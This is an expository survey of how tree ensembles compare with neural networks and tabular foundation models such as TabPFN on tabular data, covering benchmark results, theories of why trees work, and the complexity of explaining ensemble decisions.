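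Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 data sets in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* They limited the training sets to about 10,000 rows and tried about 400 random combinations of settings for each model on each data set. XGBoost ranked first, other tree ensembles came close behind, and the neural networks trailed them regardless of the number of trials. The team also altered the data to find out why. For a couple of years, the paper was the standard reference for the claim that tree-based models perform best on tabular data.

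### TabArena, Elo and the effect of tuning

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, rechecked the data sets of 13 earlier benchmarks by hand. They removed duplicates, tables not collected for a prediction task, and tables with data leaks, among others. They kept 51 of 1,053 candidates, with 500 to 250,000 training rows each. Only 12 of the data sets from Grinsztajn's benchmark remained. They also started a public leaderboard, which they keep updating.

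TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. On each data set, every pair of models plays a match, which the model with the lower test error wins. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

TabArena gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000 points. A model rated 100 points above another beats it 64% of the time, which rises to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

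Elo ignores the size of a win, so a model that is only slightly better than the others on every data set gets a very high rating. Ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool, so ratings from different tables can't be compared. For example, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard with 99 entries, in which TabFM, a pretrained model from Google, has a rating of 1,781. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) compares 37 methods and gives TabFM a rating of 1,883, although both tables use the same 51 data sets.

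A second measure, improvability, accounts for how much models differ in performance. It is the share of a model's error that would disappear if one switched to the best model for that data set. On nearly solved problems, improvability can be high even when hardly anyone would notice the difference between the models. If the best AUC is 0.998 and a model has 0.997, its error is 0.003 instead of 0.002, so its improvability is 33%.

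TabArena tests most models in three forms. The default form uses the standard settings. For the tuned form, Erickson and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best cross-validation score. The tuned and ensembled form is a weighted average of the predictions from several of these combinations. Even the default form averages eight copies of the model, each trained on a different seven-eighths of the training data. An entry called "LightGBM" is therefore at least eight boosted models, and a single model may do worse than the rated entry.

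With tuning alone, CatBoost came first. With ensembling, the top three were LightGBM and two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP. So by 2025, ordinary neural networks had caught up with boosted trees, provided that the user had the resources to train and combine many versions.

### Models that read the training table

Foundation models were already ahead on small data sets. TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, and it beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 TabArena data sets within those limits.

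Developers train such a model once, on a huge number of other tables, and then fix its parameters, whereas XGBoost trains on the user's table. The user supplies the labeled training rows and the unlabeled test rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass, a process called in-context learning. For the loan table, the input would be the ten past loans with their outcomes plus the new applicant.

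Most of these models learn from artificial tables. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. A program draws a random graph of causes and effects, picks random functions to link its nodes, and uses some nodes as columns and one as the target. It also adds noise and missing values. The network receives some rows with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest. Over millions of such tables, it learns to weigh the many processes that could have produced the rows it is given. Some of the random functions are themselves tree ensembles, so the network also trains on the steplike patterns that trees fit well.

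TabPFN's limit on dataset size has risen quickly, from 1,000 rows in the first version to 10,000 in TabPFNv2, 100,000 in TabPFN-2.5 in late 2025, and a million in TabPFN-3 in May 2026.

### A near-tie on thousands of tables

In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues published the largest comparison so far by number of data sets. They gathered 8,558 data sets and used a language model and automatic rules to cut them to 3,030. On the 1,815 that TabPFNv2 could handle, they compared the best of three boosted-tree libraries, the best of three neural networks, and TabPFNv2. Boosted trees performed best on 31.6% of these, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFNv2 on 34.5%.

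Jiang and colleagues conclude that no family dominates, but their result is weaker evidence about late 2026 than it seems. By then, TabPFNv2 was more than a year old and several versions behind. It was also the only model in its family, while the other two families each had three models and kept the best score on each table. When the models were ranked individually, TabPFNv2 had the best average rank. However, Jiang and colleagues ran every model without tuning, which probably hurt the boosted trees.

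The averages give a rough guide to where each family wins. The tables on which TabPFNv2 came first had 2,773 rows on average, compared with 6,144 for boosted trees and 8,260 for neural networks. Boosted trees also won more often when the features were skewed.

### Large tables and grouped data

TabArena includes only tables for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense. A random split suits a bank that wants to find fraud among its past transactions, but not a hospital chain that wants to use a model in a hospital it has just bought. The hospital chain needs a grouped split, in which the test set contains only hospitals that are missing from the training set. Similarly, a temporal split puts earlier rows in the training set and later ones in the test set.

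The way data are split into training and test sets can change benchmark results substantially. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that almost every model had zero error on musk, a grouped data set, when the split was random. Using a grouped split made the task nontrivial and changed the ranking of the models.

The same paper introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 data sets and 11 models. Of the data sets, 103 have random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped, and 22 have more than 100,000 training rows. These are the Elo ratings over all 142, with XGBoost's default settings at 1,000:

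| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,056 | 1,202 | 1,283 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | foundation model | 1,224 | – | – |
| TabM | neural network | 1,111 | 1,169 | 1,212 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,139 | 1,189 | 1,208 |
| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 1,205 | – | – |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 991 | 1,149 | 1,188 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,000 | 1,112 | 1,138 |
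| Random forest | averaged trees | 875 | 945 | 962 |
| Linear model | – | 792 | 854 | 889 |

Random forests perform clearly worse than boosted trees. Even a tuned and ensembled forest rates below XGBoost with default settings, and CatBoost in its best form should beat such a forest about 80% of the time. The gap on TabArena is similar. Random forests won in 2014 partly because the modern boosting libraries did not exist yet.

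The table also shows how much each model gains from tuning. LightGBM gains 158 points and CatBoost only 50, so CatBoost is the safest of the three for someone who won't tune. RealMLP gains 227 points from tuning and ensembling together. BeyondArena allowed only 25 combinations of settings per model, compared with TabArena's 200, so more tuning might have raised the scores of the trees and neural networks further. Recalibrating the probabilities would also have improved the log-loss of most of the tree models.

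The average ratings don't show how sharply the results differed between data sets. On half of the data sets, a foundation model was significantly better than every other kind of model, and on another 20%, at least one foundation model matched the best other model. On the remaining 42 data sets, the foundation models did clearly worse.

To find out what those 42 had in common, the researchers took the rank of the best foundation model on each data set, out of 28 entries, and regressed it on eight properties of the data. Only two properties had a significant effect. The best foundation model ranked 8.0 places lower on data sets with more than 100,000 training rows, and 5.9 places lower on those with a grouped split. Temporal splits, many columns and categories with many values had also seemed to hurt the foundation models, but mostly because such tables tend to be large. For example, 57% of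 the temporal data sets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Below 100,000 rows, size had no detectable effect on how well the foundation models did relative to other models.

RealMLP, tuned and ensembled, had the best average rank on the large, grouped and temporal data sets, so trees do not always win where foundation models lose. Boosted trees led only one of the 11 categories that the researchers tested. CatBoost came first on the 30 data sets with high-cardinality features, which are categorical features with more than 50 values. Boosted trees performed better relative to the foundation models as tables grew, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the number of rows and the trees' advantage. The order of the models on grouped data is uncertain because there are only 18 such data sets, and only 18 of the 351 pairwise differences between entries were significant.

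Several of the people who built BeyondArena also develop TabPFN or TabICLv2, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of foundation models, though one of them also develops RealMLP. They also found that RealMLP beat all three foundation models on 20 new data sets that would have qualified for TabArena, even though the foundation models had led on TabArena's own 51. Many of the new data sets were large or had many columns, which may explain the reversal, but the result still suggests that a lead on TabArena partly reflects which data sets it includes.

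### The leaders in late 2026

The models that BeyondArena tested were soon out of date. In September, the company Prior Labs released a new version that took first place on both TabArena and BeyondArena. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives these figures for TabArena, with times in seconds per 1,000 rows:

| Model | Elo | Improvability | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
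| TabICLv2 | 1,565 | 11.8% | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,474 | 14.3% | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,404 | 16.4% | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,394 | 16.1% | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default | 1,355 | 16.9% | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,352 | 17.1% | 693 | 1.69 |
| XGBoost, default | 1,203 | 20.1% | 1.9 | 0.12 |

TabPFN-3.5's 462-point lead over LightGBM means that it should win about 93% of their matches. Its lead over trees is even larger on the 15 TabArena data sets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, where it has 2,293 points and the best CatBoost entry has 1,600. Trees therefore no longer have the advantage on medium-sized tables, at least when a random split is appropriate.

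On BeyondArena, TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but tuned and ensembled neural networks kept the highest ratings on grouped, temporal and large data sets. On grouped and temporal data sets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks. The grouped result depends on the column that identifies the group. BeyondArena normally deletes this column when labels vary within a group, but Prior Labs restored it for its own models. This raised TabPFN-3.5 from 1,240 to 1,288 points, and from sixth place to first, on grouped data sets of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs found that only TabFM among the other models benefited from the column, but it tested only their default forms.

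NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular models soon overtook TabPFN-3.5. They were on both leaderboards by the end of October, and in November Qu and colleagues reported that the largest ranks first on TabArena, BeyondArena and six other benchmarks. A model can lead BeyondArena overall and still lose on the benchmark's hardest categories, as TabPFN-3.5 did, so Kumo Tabular's overall rank doesn't show which model is best on large or grouped tables.

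Cheng and colleagues report how boosted trees ranked in October. On TabArena, LightGBM's best entry was 25th of 99 and XGBoost's was 36th. On BeyondArena, they were 19th and 25th of 41. Causilo, another foundation model, leads LightGBM by 370 points on TabArena but only 179 on BeyondArena, so its expected share of wins against LightGBM falls from 89% to 74%. A data scientist whose tables look like BeyondArena's therefore loses less by staying with trees.

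### Why companies still use trees

A foundation model is now the first model to try for the most accurate predictions on a table of 5,000 rows. It also takes no longer to set up. Tuning and ensembling CatBoost took over 700 times as much training time as TabPFN-3.5 in the table above, although the two ran on different hardware.

Foundation models need more memory and computing time than boosted trees when they make predictions. A trained boosted model consists of thresholds and leaf values, runs on an ordinary processor, and no longer needs the training data. A foundation model uses the training rows for every prediction, so the server must keep either those rows or a processed copy of them in memory. Prior Labs and NVIDIA both reduce the computation by making this copy once and reusing it, but the copy grows with the table. Without a stored copy, the computing time of TabPFN-3.5 grows with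 the square of the number of training rows once there are more than about 128,000.

Foundation models also usually need a graphics processor (GPU). In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured 151 milliseconds per batch for TabICLv2 on a GPU and 1.2 milliseconds for CatBoost on one core of an ordinary processor. They give the example of a fraud check that must return a result within 2 milliseconds. TabICLv2 is too slow for this, however accurate it is.

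Licensing has been another obstacle. The published weights of TabPFN-3.5 are free for research and testing, but companies must pay to use them in production. This restriction matters less now that NVIDIA has released Kumo Tabular under open licenses.

CatBoost with default settings seems a good low-compute option for users who stay with trees. In the table, it is only 39 points behind its tuned and ensembled form, took less than a two-hundredth of the training time and predicts 17 times faster.

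### Training trees to copy a foundation model

Tanna and colleagues tried to get some of a foundation model's accuracy at the speed of trees. They used distillation, in which a slow, accurate "teacher" model labels the training data with probabilities and a fast "student" model learns from those labels. Repayment probabilities of 0.9 for one loan and 0.55 for another give the student more information than labeling both loans "repaid" would.

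A teacher model that takes the training table as input can copy the label of any row already in it. In one example, the teacher gave the true class a probability of over 99.9%, which adds nothing to the original label. Tanna and colleagues therefore divided the training data into five parts and had the teacher label each part using only the other four as input. Out-of-bag predictions solve the same problem in a random forest.

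They tested this on 153 classification data sets:

| Model | Mean AUC | Time per prediction call | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (teacher) | 0.908 | 151 ms | GPU |
| XGBoost trained on TabICLv2's labels | 0.882 | 1.9 ms | one CPU core |
| CatBoost | 0.876 | 1.2 ms | one CPU core |

Tanna and colleagues report that the student keeps 96.5% of the AUC of the best teacher on each data set. This is weak evidence that distillation helps, because ordinary CatBoost's mean AUC is already 96% of TabICLv2's. XGBoost without a teacher had a mean AUC of 0.872, so distillation closed a little over a quarter of the gap between it and TabICLv2.

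The student beat CatBoost on only 51% of the data sets, but its average win (0.021) was larger than its average loss (0.010). The CatBoost baseline, "tuned" according to the paper's abstract, used the same fixed settings on every data set. Each result also comes from a single run. The student's average advantage was 0.006, small enough that a properly tuned CatBoost might match it.

Nearly all of the benefit came from tables with few features. The student's AUC was on average 0.011 higher than CatBoost's on tables with 21 features or fewer, but only 0.001 higher on tables with more. Distillation can also lower the AUC when the teacher is the weaker model. On a data set of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.978, the teacher 0.972, and the student 0.950.

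## Why do tree ensembles suit tabular data?

Researchers attribute the long lead of tree ensembles on tabular data to four properties of trees: they test one feature at a time, use only the order of a feature's values, can change their predictions abruptly between nearby inputs, and skip features that don't improve a split. These built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, make some patterns easier to learn than others, so they help only if the data contain the easier patterns.

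Tree ensembles performed best in a 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, who then ran what they believed were the first experiments on why. They altered data sets in ways that should help or hurt one kind of model, then measured how accuracy changed. The experiments used the benchmark's 15 classification data sets with only numeric features. The neural networks included a ResNet, whose first layer mixes all the features, and an FT-Transformer, which first processes each feature separately.

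### Only the order of values matters

A tree compares a feature with a threshold, so the available splits depend only on the order of the training values. Replacing income with its logarithm leaves the applicants in the same order, so a tree grown on the logarithms makes the same predictions for the training rows. Predictions for new cases can differ slightly because software often puts the threshold halfway between two training values. In the loan table, the halfway point between incomes of 31 and 39 is 35, but on a logarithmic scale it is about 34.8. An applicant with an income of 34.9 would fall below the first threshold but above the second.

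The way trees work makes them robust to skewed features and outliers, but this may not explain their accuracy. Transforming the features first can give a neural network much of the same benefit. Grinsztajn and colleagues did this in their benchmark, using ranks to give each numeric feature a bell-shaped distribution before training the networks. The trees were still more accurate, so skewed features and outliers probably explain little of that gap.

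### Fitting irregular patterns

A tree's prediction is constant within a leaf and can change abruptly at its border. A neural network can also learn abrupt changes, but its output usually varies more gradually.

To test whether this matters, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels and left the test data unchanged. They replaced each label with a weighted average of all the training labels, with nearby rows counting most. A row at distance d has weight exp(−d²/2), where d is measured in units of the chosen smoothing width. This smoothing removes narrow patterns but can preserve a single large step. For example, suppose five rows lie one smoothing width apart and have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The middle label becomes 1/(1 + 2 × 0.61 + 2 × 0.14) = 0.40, which is closer to 0 than to 1. With labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 at the same spacing, every smoothed value stays on its original side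 of 0.5.

Even light smoothing clearly reduced the tree ensembles' accuracy but barely changed the networks' accuracy. The trees had therefore been using fine patterns in the labels that helped them on the test data. Grinsztajn and colleagues infer that networks fit such patterns poorly because they are biased toward smooth functions. The experiment used only each table's five most important features, since smoothing is difficult with many features, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap on the full tables comes from irregular patterns.

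In one example, which used the two most important features of a data set on electricity prices, a random forest with default settings was 85% accurate on test data, compared with 80% for a simple network. The forest had learned narrow patterns in the date that the network missed. Settings that let a network learn these patterns exist but were hard to find. Patterns tied to particular dates are less useful for predicting future prices than for filling in missing cases from the same period, so the forest's advantage may depend on how the data are split into training and test sets.

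### Skipping useless features

A tree uses a feature only if a split on it beats every split on the other available features. A plain network starts by giving every feature some weight and has to learn from the data which weights should be close to zero.

Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked the features of each table by their importance in a random forest and removed the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when up to half of the features were removed. The removed features might have been useful but redundant, so the researchers also trained boosted trees on those features alone. These models did poorly, which suggests most of the removed features carried little information.

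Removing features narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the tree ensembles. Adding columns of random noise widened it, because the ResNet lost more accuracy than the trees did. The noise test is clearer evidence, since removing features also discards some useful ones. Noise columns affected the FT-Transformer much less than the ResNet, but it was still less accurate than the trees on the benchmark, so useless features can't fully explain the trees' advantage.

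Trees are vulnerable to noise too, particularly on small tables. In the loan table, a random numeric column has a 2 in 210 chance of perfectly separating the six repaid loans from the four others. With 100 such columns, there is a 62% chance that at least one does so, and the tree would choose it over debt ratio. Random forests have a further problem because they consider only a random sample of features at each split. If the table had 100 noise columns alongside its four real features, Breiman's larger setting would draw seven features per split, and about 75% of the draws would contain no real feature. Boosted trees that consider every column avoid this second problem.

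### What happens when the features are mixed

Rotating a table replaces its columns with weighted sums of those columns, chosen to preserve the distances between rows. For example, rotating two features by 45 degrees turns them into their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The rotation loses no information, but a simple test such as "income at most 35" now involves both new columns. A tree that tests one column at a time has to approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase. If the boundary is the diagonal of a square with evenly spread cases, a staircase of five equal steps misclassifies 5% of the cases, and one with ten steps misclassifies 2.5%.

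Grinsztajn and colleagues applied random rotations to both the training and test data. The ResNet's accuracy did not change, but the other models became less accurate. The ranking reversed, so that the networks outperformed the trees and the ResNet outperformed the FT-Transformer. This is strong evidence that the trees' lead depended on the original columns, because the rotated tables contained the same information. The size of the reversal is weaker evidence of how much the networks were losing on the original data, since rotation makes the task harder for trees.

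*Back To The Roots* (2023) reports a similar test on particle-physics data, where the task was to find unusual events from imprecise labels. Rotating the data halved the boosted trees' best score, and when the rotated data also included three noise features, the trees did no better than chance.

### Ng's result on irrelevant features

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives a theoretical link between rotation and useless features. It calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Ng proved that for any such method there is a simple problem that it learns slowly, in which the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. With n features, reaching an error rate of ε requires a number of training rows at least proportional to n/ε.

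The number of rows a good feature-selection method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 therefore raises the number of rows it needs by about half, whereas the lower bound for a rotationally invariant method rises tenfold.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains why trees have an advantage. A rotationally invariant method has the same expected error on every rotated version of a problem, so it can do no better on the original than a method that must handle all the rotations. With n columns, such a method treats the relevant feature as one of infinitely many possible directions in n-dimensional space, while a tree splits only along the n directions that correspond to columns.

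Ng's experiment compared two versions of logistic regression, a model that computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. One version penalized the sum of the squared weights, which makes it rotationally invariant. The other penalized the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. With 100 training rows and one relevant feature out of 1,000, the invariant version had an error rate close to 50%, while the other's remained low. Because the two models differed only in the penalty, this comparison isolates the effect of rotational invariance better than comparing a tree with a network.

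Ng's lower bound doesn't apply to trees because they are not rotationally invariant, but this doesn't prove that trees are good at selecting features. Their robustness to noise columns is an experimental finding. The bound is also a worst case, and Ng was most concerned about tables with far more features than rows, whereas the tables in the rotation experiment had between 5 and 54 features and mostly thousands of rows. Ng's result plausibly explains the ResNet's losses there, but this is an inference.

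Neural networks can also avoid the bound. Ng counts standard networks as rotationally invariant only if their initial weights favor no direction. Processing each feature separately before mixing them also breaks the invariance, and Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest this is why several different ways of doing so have improved networks on tables. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* describes a network that beats the bound when trained by ordinary gradient descent but not when trained by another method. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) found that very wide networks did well on small tables and suggested that setting the initial weights differently could help close the gap with trees.

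### Why averaging overfitted trees works

The explanations so far cover what a single tree can learn, but not why a random forest predicts well even though each of its trees fits the noise in its own training sample. The variance formula for averages explains part of this, but researchers disagree about the rest.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue that interpolating the training data, which means fitting it perfectly, is an advantage. Their simplest example has 400 training rows spread evenly over a square, of which a random 80% are positive. The best rule is to predict "positive" everywhere, but an interpolating model has to predict "negative" at the 80 negative rows. It can still do well if each of these mistakes affects only a tiny area.

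In a second example, the label depends on whether a case lies inside a circle, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The two examples gave these results:

| Model | Share of the square matching the best rule (noise only) | Error rate (circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 79% | 20% |
| AdaBoost | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | 94% | 13% |
| Single pruned tree | – | 18% |
| Best possible rule | 100% | 10% |

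AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, gives misclassified rows more weight when growing the next tree. The nearest-neighbor model copies the label of the closest training row, so every negative row affects its whole neighborhood. In the forest, each tree makes wrong predictions in a region around each negative row, often a thin strip. The strips differ from tree to tree, so the vote removes most of their area. Wyner and colleagues call the result "spiked-smooth" because it is smooth in most places, with small spikes at the noisy negative rows.

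They conclude that boosting should also use large trees and many rounds, without early stopping. This advice is for predicting classes, not probabilities.

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, object that many successful forests don't interpolate. A regression forest's average includes trees that never used a given row, so it rarely equals that row's outcome. A classification forest may also get a training row's label wrong if the row is in no more than half of the bootstrap samples. With 100 trees, each row has roughly a 0.5% chance of this, which makes about five such rows in a table of 1,000. They also note that the argument for interpolation applies equally to bagging alone, so it can't explain what the random choice of features adds.

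In their view, this random choice works as regularization, meaning that it limits how closely the model can follow the training data. They measured this with degrees of freedom:

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is a training outcome, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The measure is high if changing a training outcome changes the model's prediction for it a lot. For trees of a given size, considering fewer features per split lowered the measure.

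If randomly choosing features is a form of regularization, it should help most when the data are noisy. Mentch and Zhou compared bagging with forests that considered a third of the features at each split, on simulated data where the variance of the signal ranged from 0.05 to 6 times that of the noise. As the signal grew stronger, the forests' advantage shrank until bagging performed better, and the best number of features per split rose. These results are a problem for Wyner and colleagues' account, which attributes the success of forests to data with little noise. They also give users a reason to tune the number of features instead of assuming that more randomness is better.

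Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) try to reconcile the two accounts in *Why do Random Forests Work?* They treat a forest's prediction as a weighted average of the training outcomes. For example, a forest might have two trees that separate the two rows of a table at different thresholds. For each training row, both trees predict that row's own outcome. For a new case between the thresholds, one tree predicts the first row's outcome and the other predicts the second's, so the forest gives each row a weight of ½. The forest therefore acts like a nearest-neighbor model that uses one neighbor for each training row and two for the new case. In general, the effective number of neighbors is 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of row i.

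By this measure, forests smooth more on new cases than on training rows, as Wyner and colleagues had proposed. The difference also appears in forests that don't interpolate, and it depends on the randomness in how the trees grow. Curth and colleagues therefore treat "spiked-smooth" behavior as a special case of Mentch and Zhou's regularization. But they criticize degrees of freedom as a measure, because a single tree and a large forest with the same settings had about the same degrees of freedom, even though the forest predicted better.

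The remaining disagreement is over whether forests also reduce bias. Mentch and Zhou attribute the benefits of forests to lower variance alone. Curth and colleagues found that forests beat single trees on new cases even when the simulated outcomes had no noise, and they argue that averaging also reduces a kind of bias. Suppose the true value for a new case is 0.5, but every possible tree predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability. The trees are right on average, so by the usual definition they have no bias and the forest only reduces variance. But Curth and colleagues would count the trees as biased because no single tree can predict 0.5, whereas a forest can. Both sides would agree on the forest's predictions in this example, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

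This explanation fits boosting less well. Curth and colleagues found that boosted trees also smooth more on new cases than on training rows. But adding trees makes a boosted model less smooth overall, while it makes a forest smoother. None of these theories explains why trees beat networks, because averaging several networks also improves their predictions.

### How much the choice of model matters

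*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 data sets and concluded that the debate between trees and networks was overemphasized. On about a third of the data sets, trying 30 combinations of settings for CatBoost improved the results more than choosing between the best boosted model and the best network, both with default settings. On many others, a simple model such as logistic regression or a random forest did about as well as any other.

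Where the choice did matter, boosted trees tended to do better on irregular data. McElfresh and colleagues measured irregularity by combining five properties, including how much tail heaviness varies between features. The result is consistent with the fact that a feature's scale doesn't affect trees, but it is only a correlation. Irregular tables may differ from others in many other ways, and nobody altered a table's irregularity to see whether the ranking changed.

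Later evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues' result on skewed features agrees with the earlier finding. But in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of properties on TabArena's 51 data sets and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none reliably associated with the gap between trees and networks. They also cite earlier work by Tschalzev in which such associations disappeared under better evaluation methods. TabArena's tuning and data selection are more careful than the 2023 study's, but Herre and colleagues acknowledge that 51 data sets may be too few to detect a real pattern.

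The effect of table size is also unclear. McElfresh and colleagues found that boosted trees did relatively better on larger tables, but when Grinsztajn and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 rows on the same tables, the gap between trees and networks usually shrank. The second comparison changes only the number of rows, so it is better evidence about the effect of size, though it covers only a few tables. Large tables may favor trees for other reasons, such as having more rows per feature.

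### What foundation models take from trees

Foundation models can predict accurately on tables, so accuracy doesn't require trees. The trees' inductive biases may still be useful, because a network can acquire similar ones through its design or its training data.

*TabPFN* (2022) reports that adding useless features hurt both the first TabPFN model and plain neural networks, while LightGBM's performance stayed roughly constant. The paper suggests including more useless features in the artificial tables used for pretraining. Some newer models still have this weakness. When Herre and colleagues added hundreds of independent noise columns to a problem with three useful features, TabICLv2 fell far behind TabPFN-2.6. Most of that gap closed when they made the noise columns near-copies of one another, so the number of independent noise columns seems to matter more than the total number of columns.

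TabPFN-3.5 builds one of the trees' properties into its input. For every value, the network receives its rank among the training values in the same column, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Like a tree's splits, these ranks are unaffected by any strictly increasing transformation of the column. If applicant J in the loan table had earned 900 instead of 90, the usual standardization, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, would shrink the range of the other nine incomes from 2.6 units to 0.2, but their ranks would stay the same.

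The network as a whole is still sensitive to such transformations, because it also receives the standardized values. Prior Labs passes these values through sine and cosine functions of many frequencies, which makes small differences between them easier to detect. This may help with the irregular patterns that networks tend to miss. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a similar encoding might do so.

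The rank encoding's contribution to TabPFN-3.5's accuracy is unknown. Prior Labs also doubled the width of the network and changed the artificial training tables, so the improvement over TabPFN-3 can't be attributed to any one change. Earlier versions used rank-based transformations when preparing the data, and TabPFN-3.5 dropped that step, so the new encoding may partly replace it.

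## Why is a collection of readable trees hard to interpret?

A tree ensemble is hard to interpret because it has many trees and each prediction depends on all of them. Part of this difficulty can be stated exactly, as the amount of computation needed to answer simple questions about one prediction.

### Size and overlap

A forest of 500 binary trees with 100 leaves each has 50,000 leaves and 49,500 tests, since each tree has one fewer test than it has leaves. The average path in a tree with 100 leaves has at least 6.6 tests. At seven tests per tree, one applicant's prediction depends on 3,500 tests, many of them near-duplicates such as "income at most 35" and "income at most 36.5". *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) mentions a far larger model of flight data, with 100 trees of more than 32,000 branches each.

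A single tree with 100 leaves can give at most 100 different outputs. In an ensemble, each applicant lands in one leaf of every tree, and the output depends on the combination of leaves. Suppose 20 boosted trees each split once, on 20 different yes/no features. They have only 40 leaves in total, but an applicant can land in any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of them, and each combination could have its own score.

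This model is still fairly easy to understand because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, so the model is essentially a list of 20 weights. A large number of regions therefore does not by itself make a model opaque.

### Interactions and interchangeable features

Trees with several tests on a path are harder to summarize. In the loan tree, a reader can easily see that income matters only if the debt ratio is above 0.36, because both tests are on the same path. In a forest, hundreds of trees may contain some version of this interaction, with different thresholds and with tests on other features between the two. To find out how income affects the forest's prediction at a given debt ratio, the reader has to combine the effects from all of these trees.

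Voting can also create interactions between features that no single tree contains. If three trees each test a different feature and the majority wins, changing one feature changes the result only when the other two trees disagree, so the effect of each feature depends on both of the others.

Correlated features are another problem because one can substitute for another. When a forest drew two of the loan table's four features at random, debt ratio was the first test in half of the trees. Suppose the table also had an exact copy of the debt ratio column. Seven of the ten possible pairs would contain at least one of the two columns, so each column would be the first test in 35% of the trees. Debt ratio would seem less important, although it would be just as informative, and removing either column would do little harm to the predictions.

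Retraining a forest can move splits from one correlated feature to another with little effect on accuracy, as it can in a single tree, even though real features are rarely exact copies of each other. Averaging the trees makes the forest's predictions more stable, but a forest that relied on different features could still predict about as well.

### Three questions about one decision

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study interpretability as a matter of computation. In this sense, a model is interpretable if a computer can efficiently answer certain questions about its decisions. The questions are easiest to see in a small example, whose logic comes from Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender's forest has three trees:

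| Tree | Votes to approve if |
|---|---|
| 1 | the applicant has a steady job and low debt |
| 2 | the applicant has a guarantor |
| 3 | always |

The majority wins, so the forest approves anyone whom tree 1 or tree 2 approves. One applicant has a steady job but high debt and no guarantor. Trees 1 and 2 vote against the loan, so the forest refuses it.

A **sufficient reason** is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. High debt and no guarantor are together a sufficient reason for the refusal, though neither is sufficient alone. The forest would refuse an applicant with both, whether or not the applicant had a steady job.

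The **minimum change required** is the smallest number of features that must change to get a different decision. Here it is one, since either low debt or a guarantor would lead to approval.

**Counting completions** measures how close a set of values comes to guaranteeing the decision. It fixes those values and finds the share of all combinations of the other features that give the same decision. If only "no guarantor" is fixed, three of the four combinations of job and debt lead to refusal, so the share is 75%. If only "high debt" is fixed, the share is 50%.

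For a single tree, a simple procedure checks whether a set of values is a sufficient reason. The procedure follows the applicant's branch at each test on a feature whose value is in the set, and both branches at every other test. The set is sufficient if all the leaves reached predict the same class. The minimum change is just as easy to find by counting the features the applicant would have to change to reach each leaf that predicts another class, and taking the smallest count.

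These procedures fail for an ensemble because they treat each tree separately. One tree may have an approval leaf that only people with a steady job can reach, and another tree may have one that only people without a steady job can reach. No applicant can reach both leaves, so a method has to track which leaves are compatible across all the trees.

### How much harder an ensemble is

Bassan and colleagues compare the difficulty of these questions for one tree and for an ensemble, combining their own proofs with earlier results:

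| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most d features change the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| How many completions keep the decision? | polynomial time | #P-complete |

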